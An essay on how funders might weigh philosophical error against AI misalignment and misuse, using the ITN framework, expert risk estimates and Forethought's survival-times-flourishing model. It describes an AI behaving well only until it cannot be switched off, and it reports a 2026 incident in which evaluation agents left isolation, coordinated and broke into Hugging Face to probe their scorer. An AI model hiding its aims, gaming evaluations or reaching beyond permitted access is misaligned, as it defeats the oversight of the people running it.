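# How much priority philosophical error deserves relative to AI misalignment and misuse

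## The three risks and how problems are compared

Cause prioritization compares problems by how much good additional money or work on each would do. For artificial intelligence (AI), the comparison usually covers two dangers, misalignment, in which AI systems slip out of human control, and misuse, in which people use them to do great harm. A third, less familiar candidate is philosophical error, in which humanity keeps its AI under control and out of the wrong hands but uses it to build a future based on a mistaken idea of what is good.

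### Misalignment, misuse and philosophical error

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. At worst, such systems take control from humans. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the stereotypical case as an AI whose long-run goal is a lot of paperclips, while humanity wants to flourish. Such a system might run a factory as intended for years, because good behavior keeps it in operation, and then act against its owners once they can no longer switch it off.

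Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do great harm, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or an illegitimate seizure of power. The AI may work just as its user wishes. The policy paper *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) uses the name "bad principal problem" for malicious actors who have powerful AI that is aligned to them (a principal is the person on whose behalf an agent acts). For example, a terrorist group might get hold of a capable model, remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and get its help with a pathogen. The paper's remedies are aimed mainly at malicious actors rather than at the AI's goals. It proposes that governments keep such groups away from large computing clusters, limit the open release of the most powerful models, and deter or blunt attacks through criminal law and better defenses.

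A philosophical error is a mistaken answer, acted on at large scale, to a question about value, moral status, decision or rational belief that has no agreed method of solution. Bentham's Bulldog observes in *Can AI do philosophy?* that these questions differ from others because their answers are generally unverifiable. A society may never find out that its theory of consciousness is false, whereas an engineer with a false theory of bridges finds out when a bridge falls.

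A society could make a serious philosophical error even if its AI were obedient and nobody meant any harm. Suppose it wants to create trillions of digital minds, which are minds that run as software, since a data center can house far more minds than a city can house people. It first asks whether these minds would have moral status, that is, whether what happens to them would matter for their own sake. The leading theory implies that they would, and that they would live happily, so the society builds them with the AI's help. But the theory is false, and the minds feel nothing. Most of the society's resources now sustain a population for whom nothing can go well or badly. The opposite mistake would be at least as bad. The society would decide that the minds are mere tools and work them without limit, and they would suffer.

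Under the standard definition of existential catastrophe, a philosophical error could belong in the same class as extinction. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, defines an existential catastrophe as any event that ends Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduces what it could become. The second half does not require anyone to die. An error about digital minds meets it if the loss is large and society can no longer correct the error, for example because it has written the false theory into institutions that its AIs will enforce forever. Errors that later generations notice and repair do not meet it, however bad they are while they last. So Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, already covers the worst philosophical errors.

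### Why intent alignment leaves the third risk standing

Whether an aligned AI would also take care of the other risks depends on what "aligned" means. Most of this discussion relies on the definition in Christiano (2018), *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, which calls an AI aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. This property, called intent alignment, concerns the AI's motives and not its knowledge or ability. Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who goes out to buy apples because he believes his employer likes them, when in fact she prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned even though he is mistaken about what she wants.

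An aligned AI can also make moral mistakes, and alignment in this sense doesn't include correcting them, unless that is part of trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano describes his subject as getting an AI to try to do the right thing, which he separates from figuring out which thing is right. He wants a term for the first problem partly to distinguish it from other problems, including "solving philosophy."

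Christiano's aligned AI tries to clarify its operator's preferences, weighing how important the decision is against how annoying the question would be. Asking works when the question is which fruit she likes, because she knows the answer. It works much less well for the moral status of digital minds, because she does not know the answer and may confidently give the AI a wrong one. The AI could offer her arguments instead, but that helps only if it is good at philosophy and she wants to listen, and intent alignment guarantees neither.

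Christiano chose the narrow definition because he thought the wider subproblems were likely to need totally different techniques and were much less urgent. The first reason is a good one for treating philosophical error as a separate problem. The second is a claim about priority, which we can't settle by choosing a definition.

Work on philosophical error overlaps with work on misalignment, since alignment itself may require some philosophy. *Building AIs that do human like philosophy* accepts that successful alignment may take a lot of conceptual research, but rejects the stronger idea that people must build AIs with exactly the right motivations, fit to be dictators of the universe. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that natural selection shaped human moral beliefs in ways that give little reason to think them true. They argue that these arguments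 create difficulties for posing the alignment problem, even before anyone tries to solve it. Funding such work therefore supports efforts on both risks.

### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has argued for many years that the third risk deserves attention. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai (2019) started from the premise that a good long-term future seems to require correct answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard. He initially saw three ways this could turn out well, assuming everything else about the AI goes well, and other people later suggested two more.

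Humanity could solve the important philosophical problems ahead of time and program the solutions into the AI. Dai's own experience on this front is not encouraging. *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) reports that he and others made some progress on anthropic reasoning (how to draw conclusions from the fact of one's own existence or position in the world) and on decision theory, but fully solved neither. Or people could solve metaphilosophy, which for Dai means understanding philosophical reasoning as well as people now understand mathematical reasoning. An AI with that understanding could then do the philosophy. But metaphilosophy is itself philosophy, and in 2023 Dai reported that he was not making much progress on it alone. The AI could also learn philosophical reasoning from humans, or run simulations of humans who do the thinking. Dai considers the most obvious way of speeding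 up philosophy with machine learning riskier than leaving the work to people, and he knew of no better proposal.

The two later suggestions aim to give people more time for philosophy. One is a long reflection, in which everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI arrives but before anyone colonizes space, and people then spend thousands or millions of years on the open questions. Dai guesses that at least a century would be necessary, which he thinks makes little strategic difference, and rivals would have to keep to the agreement throughout. The other suggestion requires no general halt. It relies on corrigible AIs, which stay open to their users' correction and control. Some users care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs would keep them safe and win them a fair share of the universe until the questions are answered. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* points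 out that enough users would have to care, and that their ignorance must not cause a disaster in the meantime.

Users' values may also change. In 2018 Dai described two problems that he called neglected. Well-meaning AIs might corrupt the values of the people they serve, for instance with arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. People might also set their AIs to manipulate the values of others, which looks easier than defending against manipulation because its success is easy to measure.

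One commenter dismissed this argument as one from lack of imagination. Dai answered that when people keep looking for an easy approach and find only hard ones, this is evidence that the problem is hard. That seems right, although Dai himself missed two of the five routes at first, so there may well be a sixth. Only one route has to work, so the odds of success could still be decent even if all five are hard. Dai did not give a probability for any of them.

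Another commenter, William_S, asked whether humanity needs the full answers or only answers good enough for a pretty good future. Dai conceded "a significant chance that we could just get lucky" but added that nobody who wants to minimize existential risk should count on it. William_S eventually accepted the argument as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, because large amounts of value are at risk, but rejected the stronger claim that humanity is doomed without a great deal of progress. The weaker version of the argument is more defensible, and a case for funding doesn't need the stronger one.

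Rohin Shah, who then wrote a newsletter on alignment research, was most optimistic about corrigible AI and expected that enough overseers would care about these questions. Dai replied that if AI companies compete for customers, their systems will cater to end users, most of whom would have to be careful too. If the systems answer to the companies instead, he argued, the companies will hold tremendous power, which corrupts in its own way. Shah agreed that such power would be a problem, but hoped that broader governance would stop careless users from significantly harming everyone else. A good part of their disagreement is therefore about politics, on which philosophers have no special authority. In a later interview for Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discussed whether the wisdom of the most advanced AIs is bound to lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics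 and science.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

None of this shows that philosophical error deserves the next dollar. A problem can be grave and still be a poor place to put money, because others already have it in hand or because money does not help. The usual tool for sorting this out is a framework with three factors. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference entry, Holden Karnofsky first developed it around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. In that form each factor is a ratio:

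- Scale is the good done per percent of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percent increase in resources per extra person or dollar.

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar, which is what a donor wants to know. In his 2016 talk *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt admitted that the factorization is mathematically trivial and looks as if it only complicates things. He defended it because the factors are easier to interpret and measure than the whole. He preferred to call the last factor "uncrowdedness", since some people call a problem neglected when they mean that it ought to get more resources, while the factor measures only how few resources it gets now.

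The scale of a possible danger depends on how likely it is and how much would be lost if it happened. A 10% chance of losing everything and a 50% chance of losing a fifth of everything both have an expected loss of a tenth of everything. Forethought separates these two kinds of loss by distinguishing Surviving, roughly the chance that humanity gets through this century, from Flourishing, roughly the value of the future if it does.

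An example with invented numbers shows how the factors trade off. Problem A is large and many people work on it, while problem B is smaller and harder, and almost no one works on it.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving 1% of it | 100 units | 20 units |
| Share solved by 1% more work | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| People now at work | 1,000 | 20 |
| Increase in work from one more person | 0.1% | 5% |
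| Good done by one more person | 1 unit | 2 units |

The product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 for A and 20 × 0.02 × 5 = 2 for B. One more person therefore does twice as much good on B, although A is five times as large and five times as tractable. But nobody can measure the tractability of philosophy to within a factor of four. If 1% more work on B solved only 0.005% of it, a quarter of the figure used here, one more person would do 0.5 units of good on B, compared with 1 on A.

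The two units are a marginal value, the good done by the next person. Average value can rank the problems differently. Suppose the thousand people on A have solved half of it, which is 5,000 units, or 5 each. The twenty people on B have solved 3%, which is 60 units, or 3 each. A has the higher average, but a newcomer should still choose B. Returns diminish because early workers take the easy gains, so the next person adds less than the average. Cotton-Barratt's example is that the first book on superintelligence is a pretty big deal compared to the 101st.

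Diminishing returns also limit how far the advice goes. If the tractability figure stays at 0.02% while B grows, the next person's contribution falls to 1 unit once forty people work on B, and B no longer has an advantage over A. A still has twenty-five times as many people as B at that point, and it should. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes absolute priority, which is how much the world as a whole should spend on a problem, from marginal priority, which is where additional resources should go. A donor or a graduate choosing a career mostly needs to know the marginal priority. It is therefore consistent to say that misalignment should get far more in total than philosophical error and that the next grant should go to philosophical error.

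The framework works best on narrow, well-defined problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes, according to *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, an essay on its misuse (a BOTEC is a back-of-the-envelope calculation). Misalignment, misuse and philosophical error are broad, speculative and unlike one another. A particularly relevant pitfall in the essay is that widening a cause's definition can make it look better even though the money would fund exactly the same work. Many people assume that problems seldom differ in tractability by more than a factor of 100. If a cause is redefined to include neighboring problems that are a thousand times as important, just as neglected and close to hopeless, its scale rises a thousandfold. Under that assumption its tractability falls by a hundredfold at most, so the cause looks at least ten times better.

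Philosophical error is easy to inflate in this way. If the problem is "every mistake about value that humanity might ever lock in", its scale is astronomical, but research that can be funded today might address only a small part of it, perhaps some mistakes about digital minds. The essay's remedy is to define the problem by what the available work could address, and to use that definition for all three factors. If a funder counts only the few specialists in metaphilosophy as working on the problem, it should count only the errors those specialists could prevent. A funder that includes the benefits of preventing moral catastrophe in general must also include the much larger group of people whose work makes such catastrophe less likely.

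## Estimating how likely each failure is

People who worry about AI often sum up their view in one number, "p(doom)", the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. *Varieties of Doom* argues that this number conflates several concepts. Its author sometimes gave 12% in private but never felt the figure matched any specific belief. A total of 12% is also little help to a funder choosing among three problems, since misalignment could account for nearly all of it or almost none. The funder needs separate, non-overlapping estimates for each failure.

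### Sorting scenarios without double counting

Most catastrophes have several causes, so the same scenario can easily be counted under two failures. Assigning each scenario to the failure whose removal would have prevented it avoids most of this double counting. This rule suits a funder because the benefit of preventing a failure is avoiding the catastrophes that would not happen without that failure.

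Suppose a general uses obedient AI to seize power and then rules forever. This is misuse. The AI was already doing what the general wanted, so denying the general access to it would have helped, but better alignment would not.

A harder case is an AI that its developers trained on mistaken values. Suppose a company believes that only pleasure has value and trains an AI to produce as much of it as possible, and the AI fills the reachable universe with simple, blissful minds. If the company's theory is false, the result may be about as bad as a universe of paperclips. But the AI has exactly the aims its developers intended, and better alignment techniques would only have made it pursue them more faithfully. A true theory of value would have prevented the loss, so this is a philosophical error. The same outcome would count as misalignment if the company had wanted the AI to care about many things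 and the training had accidentally left it caring only about pleasure.

The rule doesn't settle cases where two failures contribute to the same loss. Suppose the general also holds a false theory about which minds matter morally and builds it into the permanent order. Either stopping the coup or correcting the theory might have prevented the loss. To avoid counting such a scenario twice, one can assign it to whichever failure came first, here misuse. This is only a convention for adding up probabilities, so a funder should still credit both kinds of work with the chance of preventing the loss.

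Failures can also be sorted by who acts. An overview of AI misuse by the Center on Long-Term Risk uses "misuse risks" for existential risks that arise from human decisions and "accident risks" for cases such as a takeover by a misaligned AI. Under that scheme, a well-meaning government that acts on a false theory of consciousness and a terrorist with a pathogen are both misuse risks. But the measures that keep pathogens from terrorists would not prevent the government's mistake, so a funder has reason to separate the two.

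### Christiano's breakdown

In 2023 Christiano published guesses that come close to separating the three failures. He gave a 46% probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's guess | Closest failure |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% | Misalignment |
| Those systems don't take over, but they build smarter ones that eventually do | 7% | Misalignment |
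| Most humans die for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism | 9% | Misuse, roughly |
| Humanity messes up in some other way during a period of rapid technological change | 15% | Philosophical error, very roughly |
| Total | 46% | |

The first two rows make up Christiano's 22% for AI takeover. The 9% fits misuse only loosely, because a war could break out during a period of rapid change without anyone misusing AI. The 15% in the last row fits philosophical error even less well. His examples there are driving ourselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments. Unwise commitments sound like philosophical error. But a permanent dystopia could be the work of the general with obedient AI, which is misuse under the sorting rule, and people might go crazy because someone deliberately used AI to manipulate them. If such cases made up two thirds of the 15%,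 5% would be left for philosophical error.

Christiano also warned that his estimates have 0.5 significant figures, and that he might say 50% one day and 66% or 33% on another. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built systems had much to do with his job. He advised against deferring even to that estimate, and more strongly against deferring to the others, which include the one that matters most for the third risk.

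Wei Dai replied that his own total was 80 to 90%. He had thought Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%, so he was surprised by how little they disagreed. He also wondered what to call the 46%, since most of it was not "from AI" on Christiano's view. Dai did not split his own figure, so it can't be used as a probability of philosophical error, though his argument from philosophical difficulty suggests that such error makes up a good part of it.

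Another commenter had similar numbers for takeover but was more skeptical of existential catastrophe without one, because they thought the world is very robust and derailing it would take active effort. This is a good reason to doubt the 9%, since it is hard to kill most of humanity, but a weaker reason to doubt the 15%, because a philosophical error need not derail anything. A stable, prosperous society could carry out its plans competently and still be wrong about what is worth doing. Robustness might also help with this kind of error if it includes a habit of noticing and correcting mistakes, but only while correction remains possible.

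The same commenter suspected that the numbers resembled Christiano's mostly because explicit probabilities are uninformative in this domain.

In all his estimates, Christiano assumes that people will do their best to avoid these dangers. When a reader asked about a world without such efforts, he raised the chance that human-built systems take over from 15% to about 50%. The 15% figure therefore depends partly on work he expects others to do, and a funder who took it as a reason to neglect misalignment would undermine that assumption. Christiano didn't estimate how likely the other failures would be without such efforts, so we can't tell from his numbers how much effort would reduce them. One reader suggested that they might be harder to influence because they come later.

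### Surveys of experts

For their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 and received 75 responses. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then give a probability for each of five scenarios and one for all other scenarios combined.

Three of the five scenarios involved misaligned AI. In the first, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In the second, developers accidentally train many systems to seek influence. In the third, AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people actually care about. The other two scenarios were deliberate misuse of AI and a war made worse by AI. The median answer for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The median respondent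 gave the three misalignment scenarios 50% in total, leaving about half of the risk for war, misuse and everything else. That total is more than the sum of the three medians because medians of separate answers need not add up.

The survey's definitions resemble the sorting rule in two respects. A war counted only if no catastrophe would have occurred without the developments in AI, and misuse excluded cases already counted as war. But the survey had no category for philosophical error. Some of it may fall under "other scenarios", most of which had no public write-up, and some under the goals that are easy to measure. If people choose a measure because they wrongly believe it captures what matters, that is a philosophical error under the sorting rule, but if they know better and cannot train the AI to pursue anything else, it is misalignment.

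The respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers selected at random) to 6 (as certain as one would be about the odds of a fair die). For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. Clarke and colleagues took the disagreement among respondents as their key result, and it is better supported than any of the medians.

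*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) puts total existential risk by 2100 at about one in six, with about 10 percentage points from AI. It also reports that forecasters on Metaculus, an online prediction platform, put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% as of March 2026, with about 3 points from AI. AI accounts for more than half of the risk in both estimates, although the totals differ by a factor of three. The Metaculus figure leaves out most philosophical errors, because a civilization can be badly wrong about value and still have a large population.

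A much larger survey has a similar limitation. In 2023, researchers asked 2,778 people who had published AI papers several questions about extinction, including one about the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered that question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The audience at a Harvard event, who had chosen to attend and answered a slightly different question, gave a mean of 50.5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the original question to language models, but the models learned from text in which people discuss such estimates, so their answer is hardly independent evidence.

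In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in the 2023 survey, objected that it asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. His main concern was that vague talk of extinction draws attention away from urgent present problems. The missing mechanism also makes the answers hard to use for dividing money among the risks, since a respondent who imagined an engineered plague and one who imagined a misaligned AI could both have written 5%. The question also doesn't cover a future in which humanity survives and stays in control but is mistaken about what to do with its power.

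Asking better-informed experts might not settle the matter. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the arguments could make people worry, or people who already worry could be more likely to learn about them.

### A more recent split

In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives estimates that can be compared with Christiano's. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans can't stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate humanity, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential. Assuming these AIs get what they want, the total chance of either outcome is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, or 44%.

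This is close to Christiano's 46%, and it divides similarly, into 20% for AI that eliminates humanity and 24% for everything else. But Alexander's "something else" differs from Christiano's in that he mentions AIs that are only partly misaligned, AIs aligned to a regime with abhorrent values, and a bioweapon or nuclear war along the way. Under the sorting rule, the first counts as misalignment and most of the rest as misuse, so little of the 24% is clearly philosophical error.

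Two other estimates in the same essay come closer to the chance of philosophical error. Alexander gives a 40% chance that the world of 2100 looks like utopia to its inhabitants, and a 20% chance that it also looks like utopia to us. That leaves a 20% chance of a world that looks like utopia only to its inhabitants. One of his examples is a society that keeps everyone very happy with entertainment but sacrifices important parts of the human condition.

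However, these 20 points don't measure the probability of philosophical error. We might be mistaken, in which case the inhabitants really do live in a utopia. They might also know that their entertainments are bad for them but lack the willpower to stop, which isn't a philosophical error. A bad situation in 2100 might also be temporary. On the other hand, the 20% in which both they and we see a utopia could contain a shared error, for example about whether the digital servants suffer.

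These estimates make it reasonable to put the risk of philosophical error between one and fifteen percent, with a real possibility that Dai is right and it is higher. The range is a judgment based mostly on guesses about mixed categories. It does not establish that philosophical error is less likely than misalignment, but it does not support treating the two as equally likely either.

### What the incidents of 2026 change

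In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Nobody had asked them to break in, so the incident is a small case of misalignment under the sorting rule.

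Some people changed their minds a great deal. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone at an AI safety organization who had put p(doom) between 5 and 15% and had found it ridiculous that an AI would break out during a lab evaluation. The writer now expects serious loss of control by default unless society responds, but thinks it more likely than not that society will respond in a way that prevents that default.

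How far an estimate should move depends on how much more likely such an incident is in a world headed for takeover than in one that isn't. If we start from Christiano's 22% and suppose, for illustration, that the incident is twice as likely in the first kind of world, the odds of takeover double from 22:78 to 44:78, or about 36%. Someone who already expected AI agents to cheat on tests in either kind of world should use a ratio closer to one, so their estimate would barely change. A frightening incident can also lower the risk by prompting people to act. Alexander gives a 50% chance that, before the point of no return, there will be a "warning shot", a disaster or near-disaster that scares people about AI as much as September 11 scared them about terrorism. The July attack has not obviously scared people that much, but it may have had some of the same effect.

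The attack is also evidence about misuse. Agents that can break into a company unprompted could presumably do it at a criminal's request. But misuse also requires someone with the motive and the access, and defenders can use capable AI too. The incident is stronger evidence about misalignment, because it is evidence of how AI agents use their abilities as well as of the abilities themselves. In a survey that ended on June 10, a few weeks before the attack, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked its panel about financial losses from cybercrime and about large economies sliding into authoritarianism. Asking the panel again would show how much its forecasts have changed, and the forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens.

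Forecasts of philosophical error cannot be tested against comparable incidents, because a society that acts on a false theory may never find out that it is false. Past moral errors such as slavery show that whole societies can be confidently wrong about who counts morally, but people recognized those errors only after their moral views had changed. Because these are all errors that people eventually recognized, they are also little help in estimating how often a society makes one that it never discovers.

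A funder who updates only on incidents will tend to move money toward misalignment and misuse. Part of that shift is justified. If the probability of takeover rises from 22% to 36% and the other outcomes keep their relative probabilities, Christiano's 15% for other failures falls to about 12%, because there are fewer futures in which humans are still in charge and able to make the mistake. But the absence of visible philosophical disasters doesn't justify lowering the figure further, since we would expect to see none at this stage whether the risk were 1% or 15%.

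## Estimating how much value is lost if humanity survives but errs

A funder needs to know both how likely philosophical error is and how much it would reduce the future's value. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, offers a way to estimate such losses by modeling the value of the future as S × F, where S is the chance of surviving and F is the degree of flourishing. Philosophical error is one of several things that can lower F.

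### How the model works

Value here means the difference that life from Earth makes to the universe, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. The best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of one's expectations, so about one future in ten thousand would turn out better.

The derivation starts by separating the value we expect before 2100 from the value we expect afterwards. If the long run matters as much as longtermists believe, nearly all of the value lies after 2100, so the model drops the first part. The rest depends on whether humanity survives the century:

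EV(future) = P(survive) × EV(future if we survive) + P(don't survive) × EV(future if we don't)

Forethought defines survival so that the second product is close to zero. It counts humanity as surviving if nothing has happened by 2100 that practically guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero value.

Humanity could still get through this century and fail in a later one. But a civilization that lasts a few more centuries achieves almost nothing compared with one that lasts a billion years, so the model gives that case a value of roughly zero too. This leaves three factors:

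EV(future) ≈ P(survive this century) × P(survive later, given that) × EV(future if both)

The final step assumes that nothing we do now changes the middle factor. That factor then scales every option equally, so it doesn't affect which option is best, and we can drop it to get S × F.

The model also works only if F is positive, since otherwise a higher chance of survival would make things worse. Forethought thinks relaxing the assumption about later survival would strengthen the case for work on F, because protecting later centuries looks more like that work than like preventing a near-term catastrophe. The assumption of longtermism matters more, because someone who also gives weight to people alive today has a strong reason to prevent extinction that S × F leaves out.

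Under this definition of survival, a philosophical error that locks in a future worth 0.05% of the best counts as a failure to survive, even if nobody dies and everyone is content. An error that leaves a future worth 5% of the best counts against F instead. Most of the comparison below concerns this second kind of error, which is severe but leaves something of value.

### Where the ratio of 36 comes from

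MacAskill illustrates the model with S = 80% and F = 10% in *Introducing Better Futures* (2025). The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the best feasible future. If survival became certain, the expected value would rise to 1 × 0.1 = 10%, a gain of 2 points. If flourishing became perfect while the risk to survival stayed the same, it would rise to 0.8 × 1 = 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would add as much expected value as making survival certain.

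These numbers are close to his own views. In a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he estimated existential risk at a little below 20%, though not ten times lower.

In general, eliminating existential catastrophe gains (1 − S) × F, and eliminating the shortfall in flourishing gains S × (1 − F). Forethought considers three other pairs of inputs reasonable, and they give very different ratios between these two gains.

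| S | F | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

The ratio grows quickly because S and F each affect both of the gains it compares. When S is 99%, little risk is left to remove, and when F is 1%, survival adds little value. Both shrink the gain from certain survival, which falls from 17.5 points to 0.01 across the table, while the gain from perfect flourishing only triples.

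The ratios are the same whether we reduce each problem by 1% or eliminate it completely, but they are smaller if we compare equal absolute changes. With S = 80% and F = 10%, one extra percentage point of F is worth 8 times as much as one extra point of S. The proportional ratio is 36, which is 4.5 times as large, because F can rise by 90 points and S by only 20. Forethought prefers the proportional comparison because it matches Cotton-Barratt's definition of scale.

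Forethought settles on a difference in scale of about 100 times, and guesses that greater neglectedness and lower tractability roughly cancel out. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, suggests that the expected ratio may be larger than the median one, since a small chance of an extreme ratio pulls the average up. But a funder who is uncertain about S and F wants to maximize the expected gain, and so should compare average gains rather than average the ratios. Suppose we give equal weight to the three pairs that Forethought considers reasonable, leaving out the illustration's 80% and 10%. Their ratios average about 3,388, but the average gain from perfect flourishing is 73.6 points, only about 12 times the 5.9 points from certain survival. Most of the expected gain from survival comes from the case where the danger is high and the future is fairly good, which the average ratio obscures because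 extreme cases dominate it.

Under this formula, high existential risk greatly shrinks flourishing's advantage in scale, but survival has the larger scale only if S is less than F. A pessimist who gives humanity a 15% chance of surviving, and expects 10% of the value of the best future if it does, would still get a ratio of 1.6 in favor of flourishing.

Other intelligent life could change both inputs. If a pandemic killed every human but spared other species, a new civilization might evolve in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth remains habitable. Forethought thinks this is more likely than not. S would then be higher than the chance that humans survive, which makes work against engineered pandemics less valuable than it seems. This hardly reduces the value of work against misalignment, since an AI that had taken over would presumably not leave the planet to a later species.

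Aliens might also have done some good with the resources that humanity will take. This reduces the difference humanity makes by the same amount in an average future as in the best one, so the proportional reduction is larger in the average future. Under Forethought's simplified formula, if aliens would otherwise have used half of those resources, an F of 10% falls to about 7.7%.

### Why F might be as low as a tenth

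MacAskill defends his low estimate of F in two essays he wrote with Fin Moorhouse. The first, "No Easy Eutopia", defines value in terms of gambles. A future is worth 10% if having it for certain is just as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. An F of 10% therefore implies that an 11% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than the future we now expect if we survive. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious, and add that calling such a gamble better doesn't mean anyone should take it.

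They ask the reader to imagine a "common-sense utopia" where a hundred billion people are very happy and free to live almost as they like, war and environmental destruction have ended, and hardly any animals suffer. Then they look for single flaws that could each remove most of this world's potential value.

A surviving civilization could err in how it treats digital beings, and it has no obviously safe choice. If humans own them as they own software today, the beings may have far worse lives than they could have had, or their servitude may be wrong even if they enjoy it. But if they get full voting rights and multiply quickly, they will soon control society, and anything distinctively valuable about human values may disappear.

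Another flaw could come from a mistaken theory of wellbeing. Hedonists think that only the quality of conscious experience makes a life go well, whereas others think that knowledge, friendship and beauty also matter in themselves. These theories have similar practical implications today because health and money help people on either view. A civilization that can design new kinds of minds will have to choose between them. It might fill the universe with blissful machines that have no friendships and understand nothing, or with rich and varied lives that contain only a fraction of the possible happiness. Either choice would lose almost all of the achievable value if the other theory is right.

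The essay also lists the questions of how many people there should be, how much suffering to accept in exchange for freedom, and whether benefits in the distant future should count for less. The inhabitants might never notice a mistake on any of these. Moorhouse and MacAskill think today's world also has a flaw of this size, since the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

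A simple model shows how a few flaws could make F so low. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. One future in a thousand has a value above 0.48, so if we take 0.48 as the value of the best feasible future, the average future achieves about 6.5% of that value.

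The model depends heavily on the factors being independent. A society that reasons well about happiness will probably reason well about freedom too. If all five factors always took the same value, the average future would achieve about 17% of the value of the best. The choice of five factors is also arbitrary, and even a long list of possible mistakes doesn't show how likely people are to make them.

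Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue from the size of the universe. On some moral views, such as classical utilitarianism, value grows in proportion to the resources used well. Humanity could in principle reach 20 billion galaxies, so on these views an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. In Forethought's model, locking in a common-sense utopia confined to our solar system this century would count as a failure to survive.

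Many people would take this as a reason to reject such views. They may think that value levels off once enough people live well, which would make a good future much easier to reach. The essay replies that most versions of this idea still make a mostly great future hard to reach. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which is probably full of other life, humanity's contribution is too small for the leveling off to matter. If the limit applies only to humanity's contribution, and good and bad things count separately, then devoting one part in 10^22 of our resources to bad things can be enough to rule out a mostly great future. A mostly great future is easier to reach on a view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that view implausible, partly because a tiny shift in the balance between vast amounts of good and bad could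 turn a future no better than extinction into a near-perfect one.

A funder doesn't have to share that judgment. In one of the essay's examples, someone gives one-third credence to a view without limits, on which a common-sense utopia is worth 0.01% of the best future, and two-thirds to limited views, on which it is worth 80%. The simple weighted average is about 53%. If F were 53%, the ratio of 36 would fall to 3.5. The essay objects that this way of averaging has an absurd result, because discovering that the universe is a billion times larger than people thought would cut the unlimited view's weight to less than a billionth. The essay's preferred methods give that view more influence, but it calls such comparisons "very thorny". The estimate of F therefore depends partly on how one answers an unsolved philosophical question.

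### Whether people would find the target anyway

A narrow target can still be easy to hit if people aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. The second essay, "Convergence and Compromise", is about whether future people would aim at the best outcome, perhaps with advice from AIs that are much better than humans at ethics.

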